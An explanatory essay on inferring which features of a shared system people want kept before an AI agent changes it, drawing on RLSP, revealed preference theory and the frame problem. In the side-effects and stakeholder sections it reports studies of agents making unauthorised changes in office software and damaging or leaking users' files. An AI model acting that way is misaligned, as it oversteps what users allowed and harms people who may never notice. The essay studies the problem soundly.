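# Inferring what people want kept in a shared system that an AI agent will change

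## What is an agent trying to find out before it changes a shared system?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as editing files or steering a robot, without a person directing each step. People often ask agents to change a shared system, which is anything that several people use or depend on, such as a room, a code library or a river. The request seldom says what the system's other users would like to keep, and most of them have never told the agent anything. The agent can look for some evidence of what they wanted in the system's existing state (its condition when the agent starts to act), because people have shaped it by their choices, perhaps over years. Economists have long inferred people's wishes from their choices. Around 2019, machine learning researchers began to build algorithms that infer a person's wishes from a single state of the world that the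 person produced.

### The storeroom

The storeroom of a community hall is an example of a shared system. A drama group, a playgroup and the caretaker have keys, and over the years they have arranged the room to suit themselves. Costumes hang on a rail, sorted by size. Chairs are stacked near the door, tins of paint sit on a high shelf, and folding screens lean against the back wall. The hall's committee wants room for new tables and asks an agent to free some space. The agent can work from photographs and an inventory, and it can hire a contractor to move, sell or dump things.

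Once a year a blood-donation clinic visits the hall and puts up the screens so that donors can lie down in private. The clinic's staff have no key to the storeroom and have never arranged anything in it. The screens have no label, and the committee's request does not mention them. If the agent dumps the screens, it frees a lot of space and does what the committee asked. Nobody who opens the storeroom that week will miss them, but the clinic will on its next visit, which may be eleven months away.

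OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes nearly the same mistake on a computer, where a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. OpenAI wants the assistant to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask when it is unsure. This approach suits the desktop because the person giving the instruction is the one who would miss the files, but it works less well for the storeroom, where the committee may have no idea what the screens are for.

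### Why instructions leave out what to keep

Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, suggest that people forget to mention what should stay the same because they are used to having those preferences satisfied and because they have so many of them. In their example, the designer of a robot waiter writes a reward function, which is a rule that scores states of the world by how much someone wants them. This one gives a point for every dish served, with an incentive to be quick. A robot that maximised the score might trail dirt and oil over the furniture, or knock over a cabinet of wine bottles in its hurry. Shah and Krasheninnikov call their list of mishaps incomplete, and a complete list seems very hard to write.

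People may also fail to mention something they would want kept because they don't know it is there. In the storeroom example, a committee that has never heard of the clinic's screens cannot ask the agent to keep them, however carefully it words the request.

McCarthy and Hayes (1969) met a related difficulty half a century earlier. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, they tried to prove in formal logic that a person who looks up a friend's number and dials it can get into conversation with the friend. The proof failed because the premises did not rule out that looking up the number made the person lose the telephone or moved the friend out of the house. McCarthy and Hayes had to add the assumption that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number in the telephone book. They noted that *n* actions and *m* facts that can change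 might require *mn* such assumptions. This is the frame problem, the difficulty of describing what an action changes without also listing everything it does not change. An agent with five possible actions in a storeroom, and 300 facts about where things are and what condition they are in, would need up to 1,500 such assumptions.

The usual remedy is to assume by default that an action leaves a fact alone unless there is evidence to the contrary. *Circumscription As A Solution to the Frame Problem* (1985) states this default, the common sense law of inertia, as "Generally, things remain as they were". Classical logic can't express a rule with an open-ended set of exceptions, so researchers had to develop new kinds of logic, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* judges the technical problem more or less solved. Philosophers still argue over the wider problem of how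 a reasoner could ever tell which consequences of an action are relevant. For example, a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard may overlook the spoon resting in the cup, and an agent that clears a storeroom may overlook the effect on an appointment next spring.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, extend the idea from facts to wishes. A reward function is likely to state the task but omit what they call the frame properties, the things the agent should not alter. The analogy is good up to a point, but the law of inertia is a rule of prediction, which works because most actions leave most things alone. An agent could correctly predict every consequence of its plan, including that the screens would be gone from the back wall, and still have no information about whether anyone would mind. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020),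 in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, make the same distinction with a robot that scratches a wall and may observe the scratch but have no way to recognise it as undesirable.

An agent needs more than a law of inertia for wishes, which would assume that people want everything left as it is unless they ask otherwise. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) considers the crudest form of this assumption, a penalty that grows with the distance between the present state and the initial one. An agent under such a penalty would resist every source of change, including other people. In the storeroom, it would try to stop the playgroup from taking out its chairs. The committee has also asked for a change, and the agent cannot work out which objects to move from a blanket preference for no change.

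### Side effects

Amodei and colleagues gave the standard example of this problem. A designer rewards a robot for carrying a box across a room, and the robot knocks over a vase of water in its path because the direct route is faster. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could damage many other things in the room. Amodei and colleagues observe that an objective that mentions only one aspect of a large environment may implicitly give no weight to the others, and the agent may then accept a major disruption for a tiny gain on its task.

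A side effect, in the plainest usage, is a change the agent causes that is not part of its task. Some researchers define the term more narrowly. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, uses it for a disruption that is unnecessary for the agent's objective. A robot that breaks a vase it could have gone round causes a side effect, but a robot that breaks eggs to make an omelette does not. In the storeroom, the agent has to remove something to fit the tables in, so the clinic's loss counts as a side effect as long as the agent could have dumped a few broken chairs instead. If the screens were so bulky that the tables could not fit without removing them, the loss would no longer count, though the clinic would be no better off. Saisubramanian and colleagues define *negative* side effects as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones. Their definition covers the clinic's loss in both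 cases, but an agent can apply it only after finding out what people desire. The plainest usage leaves that question open, so it is more useful for this subject.

Leaving open what people want kept also allows for side effects that they welcome. For example, if an agent's clear-out unblocks a fire exit, nobody will want the obstruction put back. Amodei and colleagues treat avoiding side effects as a stand-in for what designers care about, which is avoiding negative externalities (harm to people outside a transaction).

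*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how often AI agents make unauthorised changes in office software. It tests eleven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 (both since succeeded by newer models), on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In one kind of task, the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the model might also comment, unasked, on a linked internal ticket. Of 2,211 runs, 15.2% included at least one change that the user had not authorised, as did 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Many of these violations came from deliberately ambiguous requests, where any action before a clarifying question counted as a violation. On the unambiguous tasks, the share among successful runs was 4.1%. Changes counted as violations whether or not they caused harm, and some of the extra comments may have done no damage.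 To score the models, the researchers had to write out which changes the user permitted in each task, which ordinary requests don't specify.

### The house of cards

Nobody can write that list for a real storeroom, so the agent needs another source. *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (Lindner and Shah, 2021) illustrates one with a visitor who walks into a room and finds an elaborate house of cards. The visitor immediately takes care not to knock it down, though nobody has given a warning. Cards do not stack themselves, so the visitor infers that somebody built the house, and that a person who did not care about the result is unlikely to have taken the trouble. Past experience does not explain the visitor's care, since few people have been in this situation before, and neither does evolution, since hunter-gatherers did not come across houses of cards.

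Effort can also mean avoiding something. An intact vase in a busy room is evidence that the people there have walked around it. Dust on the same vase is evidence of very little, as Shah and Krasheninnikov point out, because dust gathers whatever the owner wants. In general, the existing state is evidence of a wish to the extent that the state would probably look different if nobody held that wish. The costumes in the storeroom are good evidence by this test, because someone sorted them by size and must have sorted them again after each production. The screens are weak evidence, because they would lean against the wall in the same way whether the keyholders treasured them or had forgotten them.

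Shah and colleagues turned this reasoning into an algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), on the premise that an environment in which people have been acting is already optimised for what they want. The premise also explains why side effects tend to be bad. If people have spent years improving a room, most arbitrary changes will make it worse. Shah argues in a doctoral dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, that the existing state is especially good evidence about what an agent should not change, and that people are most likely to forget to mention these wishes. If so, the method is most useful for finding wishes that instructions leave out.

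Inferring wishes from a system's current state produces what Shah calls a status quo bias, because the inferred wishes will mostly favour that state. An agent that studied only a messy bedroom would find no reason to tidy it, even if the owner had just asked it to. So the agent has to weigh what it infers against what it has been told, and inference alone will never free any space. Lindner and Shah concede that some visitors would enjoy knocking the cards down, but even those visitors know that it would count as destruction. Inference gives the agent that knowledge but not a motive to act on it, which its designers have to supply.

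### Chesterton's fence

The English writer G. K. Chesterton described a rule for such cases long before anyone had an algorithm for them. He imagined a reformer who finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and proposes to remove it. A wiser reformer refuses until the first has thought about it and can explain what the fence was for, and may then allow it. Chesterton's premise is the same as Lindner and Shah's. Someone put the fence there, so someone had a reason to. Programmers often cite the parable when they find a line of code that nobody can explain.

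Chesterton's rule forbids a reformer from removing a fence until he has found the reason for it. An agent that infers what people want instead estimates how likely it is that somebody wants the fence, and it can act on that estimate, for instance by removing things that almost certainly nobody wants. The agent can also infer that somebody wants a thing kept without knowing why, as the visitor does with the house of cards.

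Knowing the reason is more useful, though, when circumstances have changed. In *The Periodic Table*, the chemist and writer Primo Levi describes a varnish recipe that called for onion, which had once been used to test how hot the oil was. An observer who reasoned only from the cook's faithful effort would conclude that somebody cared about the onion. Learning the reason would let the observer give the cook a thermometer instead.

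For the clinic, Chesterton's rule is the safer of the two. It protects the screens even though they show no sign that anyone cares about them, and an agent looking for their purpose might well end up telephoning the clinic. The drawback is that the agent may not touch anything until it can explain every object in the room, and some of those explanations were known only to people who have since died.

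### Whose wishes, and what counts as evidence of them

A stakeholder is anyone the agent's change would make better or worse off. In the storeroom, the stakeholders include the committee, the keyholders, the clinic's staff and the donors who would rather not be seen from the hall while lying down. An observed party is a stakeholder whose choices the agent can see, either directly or through their effects on the existing state. The keyholders are observed parties because they arranged the room. An unobserved party is a stakeholder whose choices left no trace that the agent can read. The clinic's staff are unobserved parties, regardless of how much they care about the screens.

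Evidence about a stakeholder's wishes comes in two main forms. A stated preference is reported in words, as when the caretaker writes "please keep the ladder" in an email. A revealed preference is inferred from what somebody chose when other options were open. If the drama group gave up half its shelf space to keep the costume rail, that choice is evidence that the group wants the rail, whereas a boiler that has stood in the corner for thirty years because nobody can lift it is not evidence of what anyone prefers. An unstated preference is a wish about the system that a stakeholder has not told the agent. It may still be revealed, and methods that infer preferences from the system's existing state depend on this overlap. The clinic's wish to keep the screens is unstated and, as far as the agent can see, unrevealed.

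The agent is therefore trying to find out what people wanted, who wanted it, and who else the change affects.

A house of cards is evidence about what people wanted. An agent that finds paint on a high shelf has to judge whether someone put it there to keep it from children or because the shelf was empty. Better evidence and better models of human behaviour can improve that judgement.

When more than one person has a key to a room, whose wants the layout reflects is a separate question. The chairs by the door may suit the playgroup and annoy the drama group. The layout may be a compromise that none of the keyholders would have chosen alone, or it may just be how the last person to tidy left it. An agent that assumes the layout reflects a single set of wishes will attribute to everyone wishes that possibly nobody holds.

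Even if the agent knew exactly what every keyholder wanted, it would still need to find out who else the change would affect. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes the values the AI company Anthropic intends for its Claude models, asks for helpfulness that gives weight to the "different stakeholders in an interaction", meaning Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and the users. The clinic's staff don't interact with the agent, so they come under the document's separate aim of avoiding broader harms. The agent can hardly weigh a harm to them if it has no sign that they exist.

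Complaints after the fact are a poor way to learn what people wanted kept. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 analysis of reports about agents that damaged or leaked computer files, found harm outside the project the agent was working on in 42% of them. Where it was clear whether the affected user had noticed, the user realised only later in 10% of cases and remained unaware in 8%. Those shares probably understate the problem, since unnoticed damage is seldom reported.

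## When does leaving something alone show that people want it kept?

The sorted costumes in the storeroom are evidence of something the drama group did, but most of the room's contents are there because nobody has moved them. To learn what people want from those items, an agent has to treat doing nothing as a choice. The economic theory of revealed preference shows how much an observer must assume before even an ordinary purchase counts as evidence of a preference.

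### The weak axiom

*The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) traces the theory to a 1938 article in which the economist Paul Samuelson set out to remove utility from economics. Utility is a number for how much someone values a thing, and most economists of the time thought nobody could measure it. Samuelson wanted to use only purchases and prices, which anyone can record.

If a shopper buys basket A when basket B costs no more, she reveals that she prefers A. To satisfy Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference, she must then never buy B when she could afford A.

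Suppose the drama group spends £100 a year on paint and timber. In the first year, a tin of paint costs £10 and a length of timber costs £20. The group buys two tins and four lengths. In the second year, the prices swap. The table shows two ways the group might then spend its £100.

| Second-year purchase | Its cost at first-year prices | Cost of the first-year purchase at second-year prices | Weak axiom |
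|---|---|---|---|
| 1 tin, 8 lengths | £170 | £80 | satisfied |
| 4 tins, 2 lengths | £80 | £80 | violated |

If the group buys one tin and eight lengths, it shows that it prefers this basket to its old one, which would have cost only £80. The first year's choice doesn't contradict this, because the new basket would then have cost £170, more than the group had. If the group buys four tins and two lengths, its choices in the two years conflict, because each year it turned down the other year's basket when that basket was £20 cheaper.

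### Afriat's theorem

The weak axiom compares purchases two at a time, but a contradiction can involve three or more. A shopper might reveal that she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The generalised axiom of revealed preference forbids any cycle of revealed preferences in which, in at least one step, the basket the shopper turned down was strictly cheaper than the one she bought. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys what follows from this axiom.

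Anyone who maximises utility and always wants more will obey this axiom. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved the converse. If a finite list of purchases contains no forbidden cycle, then those purchases maximise some utility function that has no jumps, rises with every extra unit of any good, and is concave, which roughly means that extra units add less as they pile up.

The theorem also supplies a test. Write xₜ for the basket bought in year *t* and pₜ for that year's prices. The purchases pass if an observer can find a score uₜ for each basket, and a positive number λₜ for each year, such that for every pair of years

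uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).

The last term is the extra cost of year *s*'s basket at year *t*'s prices, and λₜ converts pounds into score. For the drama group's consistent purchases, the two conditions are u₂ ≤ u₁ + 70λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 20λ₂. With each λ set to 1, u₁ = 0 and u₂ = 30 satisfy both. For the inconsistent purchases, the conditions become u₂ ≤ u₁ − 20λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 20λ₂. Each basket would have to score lower than the other, which is impossible.

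### What the theorem takes for granted

This reasoning depends on the assumption that people want more. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that without it, every possible list of purchases fits a person who is indifferent between all baskets. Even the drama group's inconsistent purchases make sense if the group never cared what it bought.

The same difficulty is worse in a storeroom. If nobody has touched the room for a year, the keyholders may treasure everything in it or care about none of it. Economists rule out indifference by assuming that people want more, and the agent needs a substitute for that assumption.

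An economist also knows what else the shopper could have bought, because prices and her budget determine the possible baskets. An agent looking at photographs of a storeroom rarely knows whether the keyholders ever had a van, a skip or a free afternoon to clear it. If the shopper could afford only one basket, she had no real choice, so the economist can't infer her preferences from what she bought.

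Tastes also have to stay the same, since under the theorem one utility function has to explain all the purchases. If the drama group built a wooden set in the first year and painted a backdrop in the second because its tastes had changed, its purchases would break the axiom even though nobody was confused. Beck repeats an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, of someone who drinks coffee one day and tea the next because of an important meeting. Her preferences look stable only if an observer describes the options in enough detail, as coffee on a quiet day and tea before a meeting. In a room that people have filled over ten years, some things will reflect tastes they no longer have, and people will have adapted some of their tastes to things they couldn't move.

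### A stack of boxes

Suppose a stack of unlabelled boxes takes up part of the storeroom floor, and a keyholder comes and goes without touching it. This is evidence that she wants the boxes kept, but only if she noticed them, could have moved them, and would have had a reason to move them if she didn't care about them. She may not have noticed boxes behind the costume rail, and boxes full of old stage weights may be too heavy for her to move. If nobody needs the floor space, she would leave the boxes there whether or not she wanted them kept.

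A likelihood ratio measures how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose a keyholder who is indifferent to the boxes has a 5% chance of clearing them on any given day, independently of other days, and one who cares about them would never clear them. The indifferent keyholder leaves them for *n* days with probability 0.95ⁿ, and the one who cares does so with probability 1, so the likelihood ratio in favor of caring is 1/0.95ⁿ.

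Bayes' rule then multiplies the agent's prior odds by this ratio. An agent that starts at 50% has odds of one to one.

| What the agent knows | Likelihood ratio | Probability that she cares, from a 50% prior | From a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 untouched days | 2.8 | 74% | 24% |
| 100 untouched days | 169 | 99.4% | 95% |
| Any number of days, but she had no access | 1 | 50% | 10% |

Twenty undisturbed days barely raise the confidence of an agent that began by doubting that anyone wanted the boxes. A hundred days make it nearly certain, because each day multiplies the ratio again. So the agent needs some idea of how long people have had the chance to act. RLSP, the algorithm that infers preferences from a single state, depends on a similar assumption. The bottom row describes the blood-donation clinic. Its staff have no key, so even a century of undisturbed screens would be no evidence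 of whether they want the screens kept.

The 5% figure is the product of three chances, one for each condition. For example, the keyholder might notice the boxes on half of all days, have the time and help to move them on half of those, and choose to do so on one in five of the days that remain. If any of these chances is zero, the product is zero, and the ratio stays at 1 no matter how many days pass.

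The calculation also treats each day as a new chance for an indifferent keyholder to clear the boxes, which can overstate the evidence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that she would never have cleared them, perhaps because she assumes they belong to the playgroup. Then the probability that she leaves them alone cannot fall below 20%, however long the agent waits. The likelihood ratio therefore cannot exceed 5, and an agent with a 50% prior cannot become more than 83% confident. This fairly small doubt about whether she would ever have acted lowers the ratio after 100 days from 169 to 4.9.

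What someone leaves alone on one day can be stronger evidence than what they leave alone over a long period. If the keyholder spent a Saturday clearing the floor and left the boxes, she almost certainly noticed them, could have moved them and had a reason to. If an indifferent person would have removed them that day with probability 90%, the ratio for that day is 10, about the same as for 45 ordinary days. An agent with access to a calendar or a skip-hire record might do better to look for such days than to measure how long the boxes have been there.

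### Status quo bias

People may also stick with what they have just because they have it. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser (1988) named and measured this tendency in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, using questionnaires given to 486 students, mostly in the first year of an MBA. In one problem, some students were told that they had inherited cash and could choose between several investments. Others had the same options but were told that much of the inheritance was already in one of them and that changing it would cost next to nothing. Students picked an option more often when it was already in place.

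Samuelson and Zeckhauser pooled such problems and fitted a rule. When one option is the status quo, each option gets 0.83 times its share of choices in a neutral presentation, and the status quo gets about 17 percentage points more. By this rule, a candidate who would get half the vote in an open two-way race wins 59% to 41% as the incumbent. In a four-way race, an incumbent who would get 9% of the vote in an open contest gets about 25% and narrowly wins.

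Unpopular options therefore gain the most from already being in place. An agent that infers preferences from the existing state, such as what is still in a storeroom, would be most misled about the things people like least.

The students answered hypothetical questions for no money, so Samuelson and Zeckhauser also looked at real decisions. Harvard's employees could change their health plan each year, and an earlier study had found that only about 3% did. To check whether the others were just happy with their plans, Samuelson and Zeckhauser compared long-standing members with new members of the same age, who had no existing plan to stick to. Among people aged 52 to 61, half of those who had enrolled before 1980 were in the old Blue Cross plan, against about a quarter of recent joiners. In the youngest group, the shares were 27% and 6%. Some of this gap may be sensible, since changing plans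 can mean leaving a familiar doctor. But long-standing members would have had to switch more than ten times as often to bring their choices near those of new members.

These rates make the storeroom figure of 5% a day look high. If an indifferent keyholder had a 3% chance of clearing the boxes each year, ten untouched years would give a likelihood ratio of only 1.36, raising a 50% prior to 58%. Reaching a ratio of 169 would take 168 years. The Harvard figure is probably too low for an indifferent keyholder, because it includes people who liked their plan. Even at ten times that rate, reaching 169 would take more than fourteen years.

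People who keep something out of status quo bias may still mind losing it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe a small German town that the government had to move to make way for a mine. Planners offered scores of layouts, and the townspeople chose one very like the old town, whose winding streets had developed over centuries without a plan. Samuelson and Zeckhauser suspect that the townspeople would have kept any layout with such a long history. That would be a reason to doubt that the old layout was the best available, but hardly a reason to doubt that people would mind losing it. Similarly, drinkers preferred new Coca-Cola to old in blind tests, but wanted the old drink back when the company replaced it. An agent deciding what to leave alone has reason to respect such attachment, even if it began as habit.

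Leaving something alone through inattention doesn't show that people want it kept. Samuelson and Zeckhauser observe that in daily life people often have to recognise that there is a decision before they can make it, and they may not do so. An employee who has never compared health plans is not attached to the one she has, and a keyholder who no longer notices the boxes would not miss them.

### Belief and commitment

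Suppose the keyholder has noticed the boxes, needs the floor space and could easily move them, but still leaves them there. She may believe they hold the drama group's lighting cables when they actually hold mouldy curtains. The philosopher Daniel Hausman and others have objected to revealed preference in general on the grounds that nobody can infer a preference from a choice without knowing what the chooser believed. Beck gives the example of Sam, who eats a whole spoonful of wasabi, believing it is avocado cream. An observer who concluded that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful would predict Sam's later choices badly.

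Amartya Sen objected in the 1977 essay *Rational Fools* that people sometimes act from commitment, choosing what they think they ought to do although another option would leave them better off. The caretaker may hate the boxes and keep them only because of a promise to the previous caretaker. Leaving them alone would then be poor evidence that the boxes benefit the caretaker, but still good evidence that the caretaker would object if an agent dumped them. So Sen's objection is more of a problem for economists who measure people's welfare by their choices than for an agent deciding what to leave alone.

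The objection from belief is more serious for the agent, because the keyholder would probably stop objecting once she saw the curtains. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, replies that the objection shows less than critics suppose. Thoma accepts that economists must refer to people's minds when they describe the options, a concession the paper calls "limited mentalism", but argues that they can still treat a preference as a pattern in behaviour. Sam's option, for instance, would be described as a spoonful of what Sam takes to be avocado cream, and the choice would no longer imply a taste for wasabi.

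This may well make the theory workable for economics. But in the storeroom, the agent still has to find out what the keyholder thought the boxes were, and photographs of the boxes don't help with that. Beck, who rejects the behavioural view of preference, argues that a secure inference from choices to preferences is of little use if predictions also depend on beliefs that the inference leaves out. An agent about to throw out the boxes is making that kind of prediction, because it has to predict how people will react to something that hasn't happened before.

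However, the agent can estimate people's preferences without settling what preferences are. Beck separates the claim that preferences are nothing but patterns of choice from the research programme that developed tools for estimating them, and the agent needs only the tools. It can use these tools together with other evidence about people's beliefs, such as an old inventory that lists the boxes as "cables".

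### Telling preferences from mistakes

Even full knowledge of someone's beliefs would leave a deeper problem. Machine learning researchers usually allow for human error with a model called Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability that a person makes a choice *c* is

P(c) ∝ exp(β U(c)).

U(c) is the utility she expects from the choice, and β measures how reliably she picks better options over worse ones. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best option. Under this model, a keyholder who nearly always leaves the boxes alone probably gets more utility from leaving them.

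But reversing the signs of both β and U gives exactly the same probabilities, since the two minus signs cancel. The keyholder's behaviour would look the same if she wanted the boxes gone and reliably did the opposite of what she wanted. The likelihood ratio between the two explanations is therefore 1, however long the record of her behaviour. Researchers avoid the problem by assuming that β is positive, which is reasonable for people but can't be learned from any record of their choices.

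Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out the perverse keyholder. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) summarises the result, favouring simpler models of human decision-making still leaves important classes of hypotheses that no behaviour can tell apart. These include the hypothesis that people act to frustrate their own preferences. The perverse keyholder is no more complicated than the sensible one because, as the formula illustrates, she differs only by two minus signs.

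Behaviour alone doesn't show what a person wants. Someone who smokes every day may love smoking, or may want to stop and fail each morning. To choose between these explanations, an observer has to make assumptions about how people go wrong, and different assumptions will lead to different answers from the same behaviour.

### Putting the mistakes into the model

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) wrote such assumptions down in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. Their program compares many possible people, who differ in what they want, what they believe, how erratic they are and how strongly they prefer earlier rewards. It then calculates which of these people would probably have behaved as the observed person did.

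The preference for early rewards follows a curve called hyperbolic discounting. In its simplest form, a reward *d* days away counts for 1/(1 + *d*) of its full value. Someone who discounts like this will take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. On the thirtieth day, she will take the $100 instead. Some of the people in the program foresee such reversals and plan around them, and others do not.

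Evans and colleagues tried this on a simulated walker looking for somewhere to eat. The walker chose a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A program that allowed only for random error inferred that the walker preferred doughnuts. The full program gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café and had given in to temptation when the route passed close to a doughnut shop. That is not far above even odds, and it rises if the program's starting assumption is that people are less erratic.

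Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to rate explanations of a similar walk, in which somebody who usually went to the café set off towards it but ended up at the doughnut shop. The participants rated temptation as the most plausible explanation. This is good evidence that the program reasons as people do about such cases. It can't show that the program or the people are right, because the walker is invented and has no true preference to check against.

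The same discounting could mislead an agent in the storeroom. Suppose clearing the boxes would take the keyholder 10 units of effort, and the free floor would be worth 15 units to her the next day. Today the effort counts in full and the benefit counts for half, so she compares 10 with 7.5 and leaves the boxes. For the same job a week from now, she compares 1.25 with about 1.67 and decides to do it then. When the week is up, she again compares 10 with 7.5, so she never clears the boxes even though she wants them gone. After 100 days, an agent that had considered only indifference and caring would be 99.4% confident that she wants them kept.

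Adding procrastination to the list of hypotheses fixes that error, but the agent then can't tell a procrastinator from someone who cares just by seeing the boxes left untouched for more days. It has to look for other behaviour. A keyholder who twice booked a skip and cancelled it was probably procrastinating, while one who put a dust sheet over the boxes probably wasn't.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that a list of biases can be complete. If a model leaves out an important bias, the agent will mistake it for a preference. They discuss a proposal to have the agent learn people's biases along with their preferences, but something outside the data has to limit the possible errors, or Armstrong and Mindermann's problem returns. In practice, that limit comes from what psychologists and others already know about human behavior. They know a lot about behavior in familiar situations such as lunch,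 but probably less about how people treat old files in a code library.

### Choices against written instructions

Choices can be misread in many ways, so it might seem better to ask people what they want. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared learning from people's choices with asking them, in an experiment with 267 American adults. Each participant picked one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They could look back at their own choices while they wrote. Afterwards they chose for themselves in 13 new pairs, without knowing that the researchers would use these answers to test the AI. The researchers paid each participant according to a lottery that either the participant or an agent had picked, so participants had a financial reason to write useful instructions.

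Ellis and Huang then set up two agents for each person, both running on Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time. One saw the person's first 13 choices and the other saw the written instructions. The agent with the choices correctly predicted 74% of the new decisions, compared with 71% for the agent with the instructions, a small but statistically reliable difference. An agent that knew nothing about the person got 65% right.

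Two past choices were enough to match the instructions, provided that the pairs were not too easy. We learn little about someone from their choice between an obviously good lottery and a bad one, or from a box they left untouched when they had no reason to move it.

The instructions seem to have done worse because people found them hard to write. When Claude wrote instructions from a person's 13 choices, an agent that followed them got 73% right, about as many as the agent that saw the choices. So written instructions could work about as well as choices, but most people's did not. Choices outperformed instructions most for people whose decisions departed furthest from standard economic theory, perhaps because their preferences were harder to describe.

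Results varied a good deal around the average. Choices worked better for 46% of people and instructions for 28%, with a tie for the rest. People were also poor judges of which worked better for them. When asked which agent should act for them, 56% of people, excluding ties, picked the one that predicted them better, which is not reliably different from chance.

Lottery choices are close to ideal for revealed preference. Both options were on the screen, everyone had to pick one, and the session took 27 minutes on average, which left little time for tastes to change. An agent studying a storeroom has none of these advantages, so an untouched box is weaker evidence of preference than a chosen lottery. But the people in the experiment also knew exactly what their instructions had to cover, and the hall's committee may not.

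Ellis and Huang also gave some agents both kinds of evidence. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the written instructions in 67% of cases and GPT-5.4 did so in 49%. An agent in the storeroom would face a similar conflict if the committee asked for a clear floor but the keyholders' behaviour suggested that they wanted the boxes kept. Whether it removed the boxes might depend on which company had trained it.

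## How can an algorithm recover preferences from a single state of the world?

The evidence from an untouched stack of boxes builds up over weeks, but an agent that has just arrived in the storeroom has only that day's photographs. It can still reason about the weeks it missed. RLSP, an algorithm that Shah and colleagues published in 2019, infers what a person probably did to leave the world in its current state, and what preferences would explain those actions.

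Shah and Krasheninnikov explain the idea with an algorithm that would be far too slow to run. For every possible reward function, it simulates what a person with that reward would have done, and keeps the function as a candidate if she would have produced the state in front of the robot. Filling a basket with apples takes effort, and most reward functions would never lead anyone to do it, so a full basket rules most of them out. RLSP reaches a similar answer using calculus instead of an exhaustive search.

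### A reward made of features

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in gridworlds, small maps made of squares. A simulated person called Alice moves around the map first, and then a robot takes over. The robot has an exact model of how its world works, for instance that a vase breaks permanently if someone walks into it, but it isn't told what Alice wants.

The robot also has a list of features, which are numbers that describe a state. In a room with a vase, the features count the broken vases and record whether someone is standing on a carpet or at a particular door. Alice's reward for a state *s* is a weighted sum of its features:

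r(s) = θ·f(s) = θ₁f₁(s) + θ₂f₂(s) + …

Each f is a feature, and each θ is the weight Alice gives it, which the robot has to find. If her weight on broken vases is −2, she loses two points for every step that one vase is broken.

What the robot can learn depends heavily on which features the reward can use. If the reward could be any function of the state, one candidate would give a point for the exact state the robot sees and nothing for any other. A person with that reward would go straight to that state, so the candidate fits the evidence very well. Shah calls such a reward degenerate. A robot that adopted it would treat a moved chair and a burnt-down house as equally bad. When the reward depends on only a few features, Alice can't value the present state without also valuing other states that resemble it. But a designer has to choose those features, and if they leave out vases, the robot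 can't learn any preferences about vases.

### A person who usually picks the better action

RLSP assumes that Alice is Boltzmann-rational. If two actions are equally good, she picks each half the time. If one is better by one point, she picks it 73% of the time, and if it is better by three points, 95% of the time.

How good an action is depends on what it leads to, so the robot has to look ahead:

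Qₜ(s, a) = θ·f(s) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₜ₊₁(s′)

Vₜ(s) = ln Σ exp Qₜ(s, a)

πₜ(a | s) = exp(Qₜ(s, a) − Vₜ(s))

The first line gives the value Q of taking action *a* in state *s* at time *t*. It is the reward for being in *s* plus the average value of the states *s′* that the action might lead to. The second line combines the values of all the actions open to Alice into a single value V for the state. If one action is much better than the rest, V is close to that action's value. The third line gives π, the probability that Alice picks *a*. The robot starts these calculations at the last step, where there is no future to consider, and works backwards.

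RLSP leaves out β, the measure of reliability in the earlier formula, because scaling the weights has the same effect. Doubling Alice's weights changes her behavior exactly as doubling β would, so RLSP can't distinguish how much she cares overall from how reliably she acts on her preferences.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) argues for using the Boltzmann formula when an observer knows little about a person. Suppose the observer knows only the average amount by which her choices fall short of the best option. Many patterns of choice would fit that average. The formula gives the most random of them, so it adds no further assumptions about how she chooses. With two options one point apart, an average shortfall of 0.27 points corresponds to a β of 1, and a shortfall of 0.05 to a β of about 3.

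The formula is also standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training language models on people's comparisons between answers. Most researchers use the same β for every comparison. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes adjusting β so that comparisons likely to reflect a bias count for less.

### Adding up the pasts

The robot did not see what Alice did. It assumes that she acted for T steps before it arrived, and it calculates the probability of each possible past:

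p(past | θ) = p(start) × ∏ πₜ(aₜ | sₜ) P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

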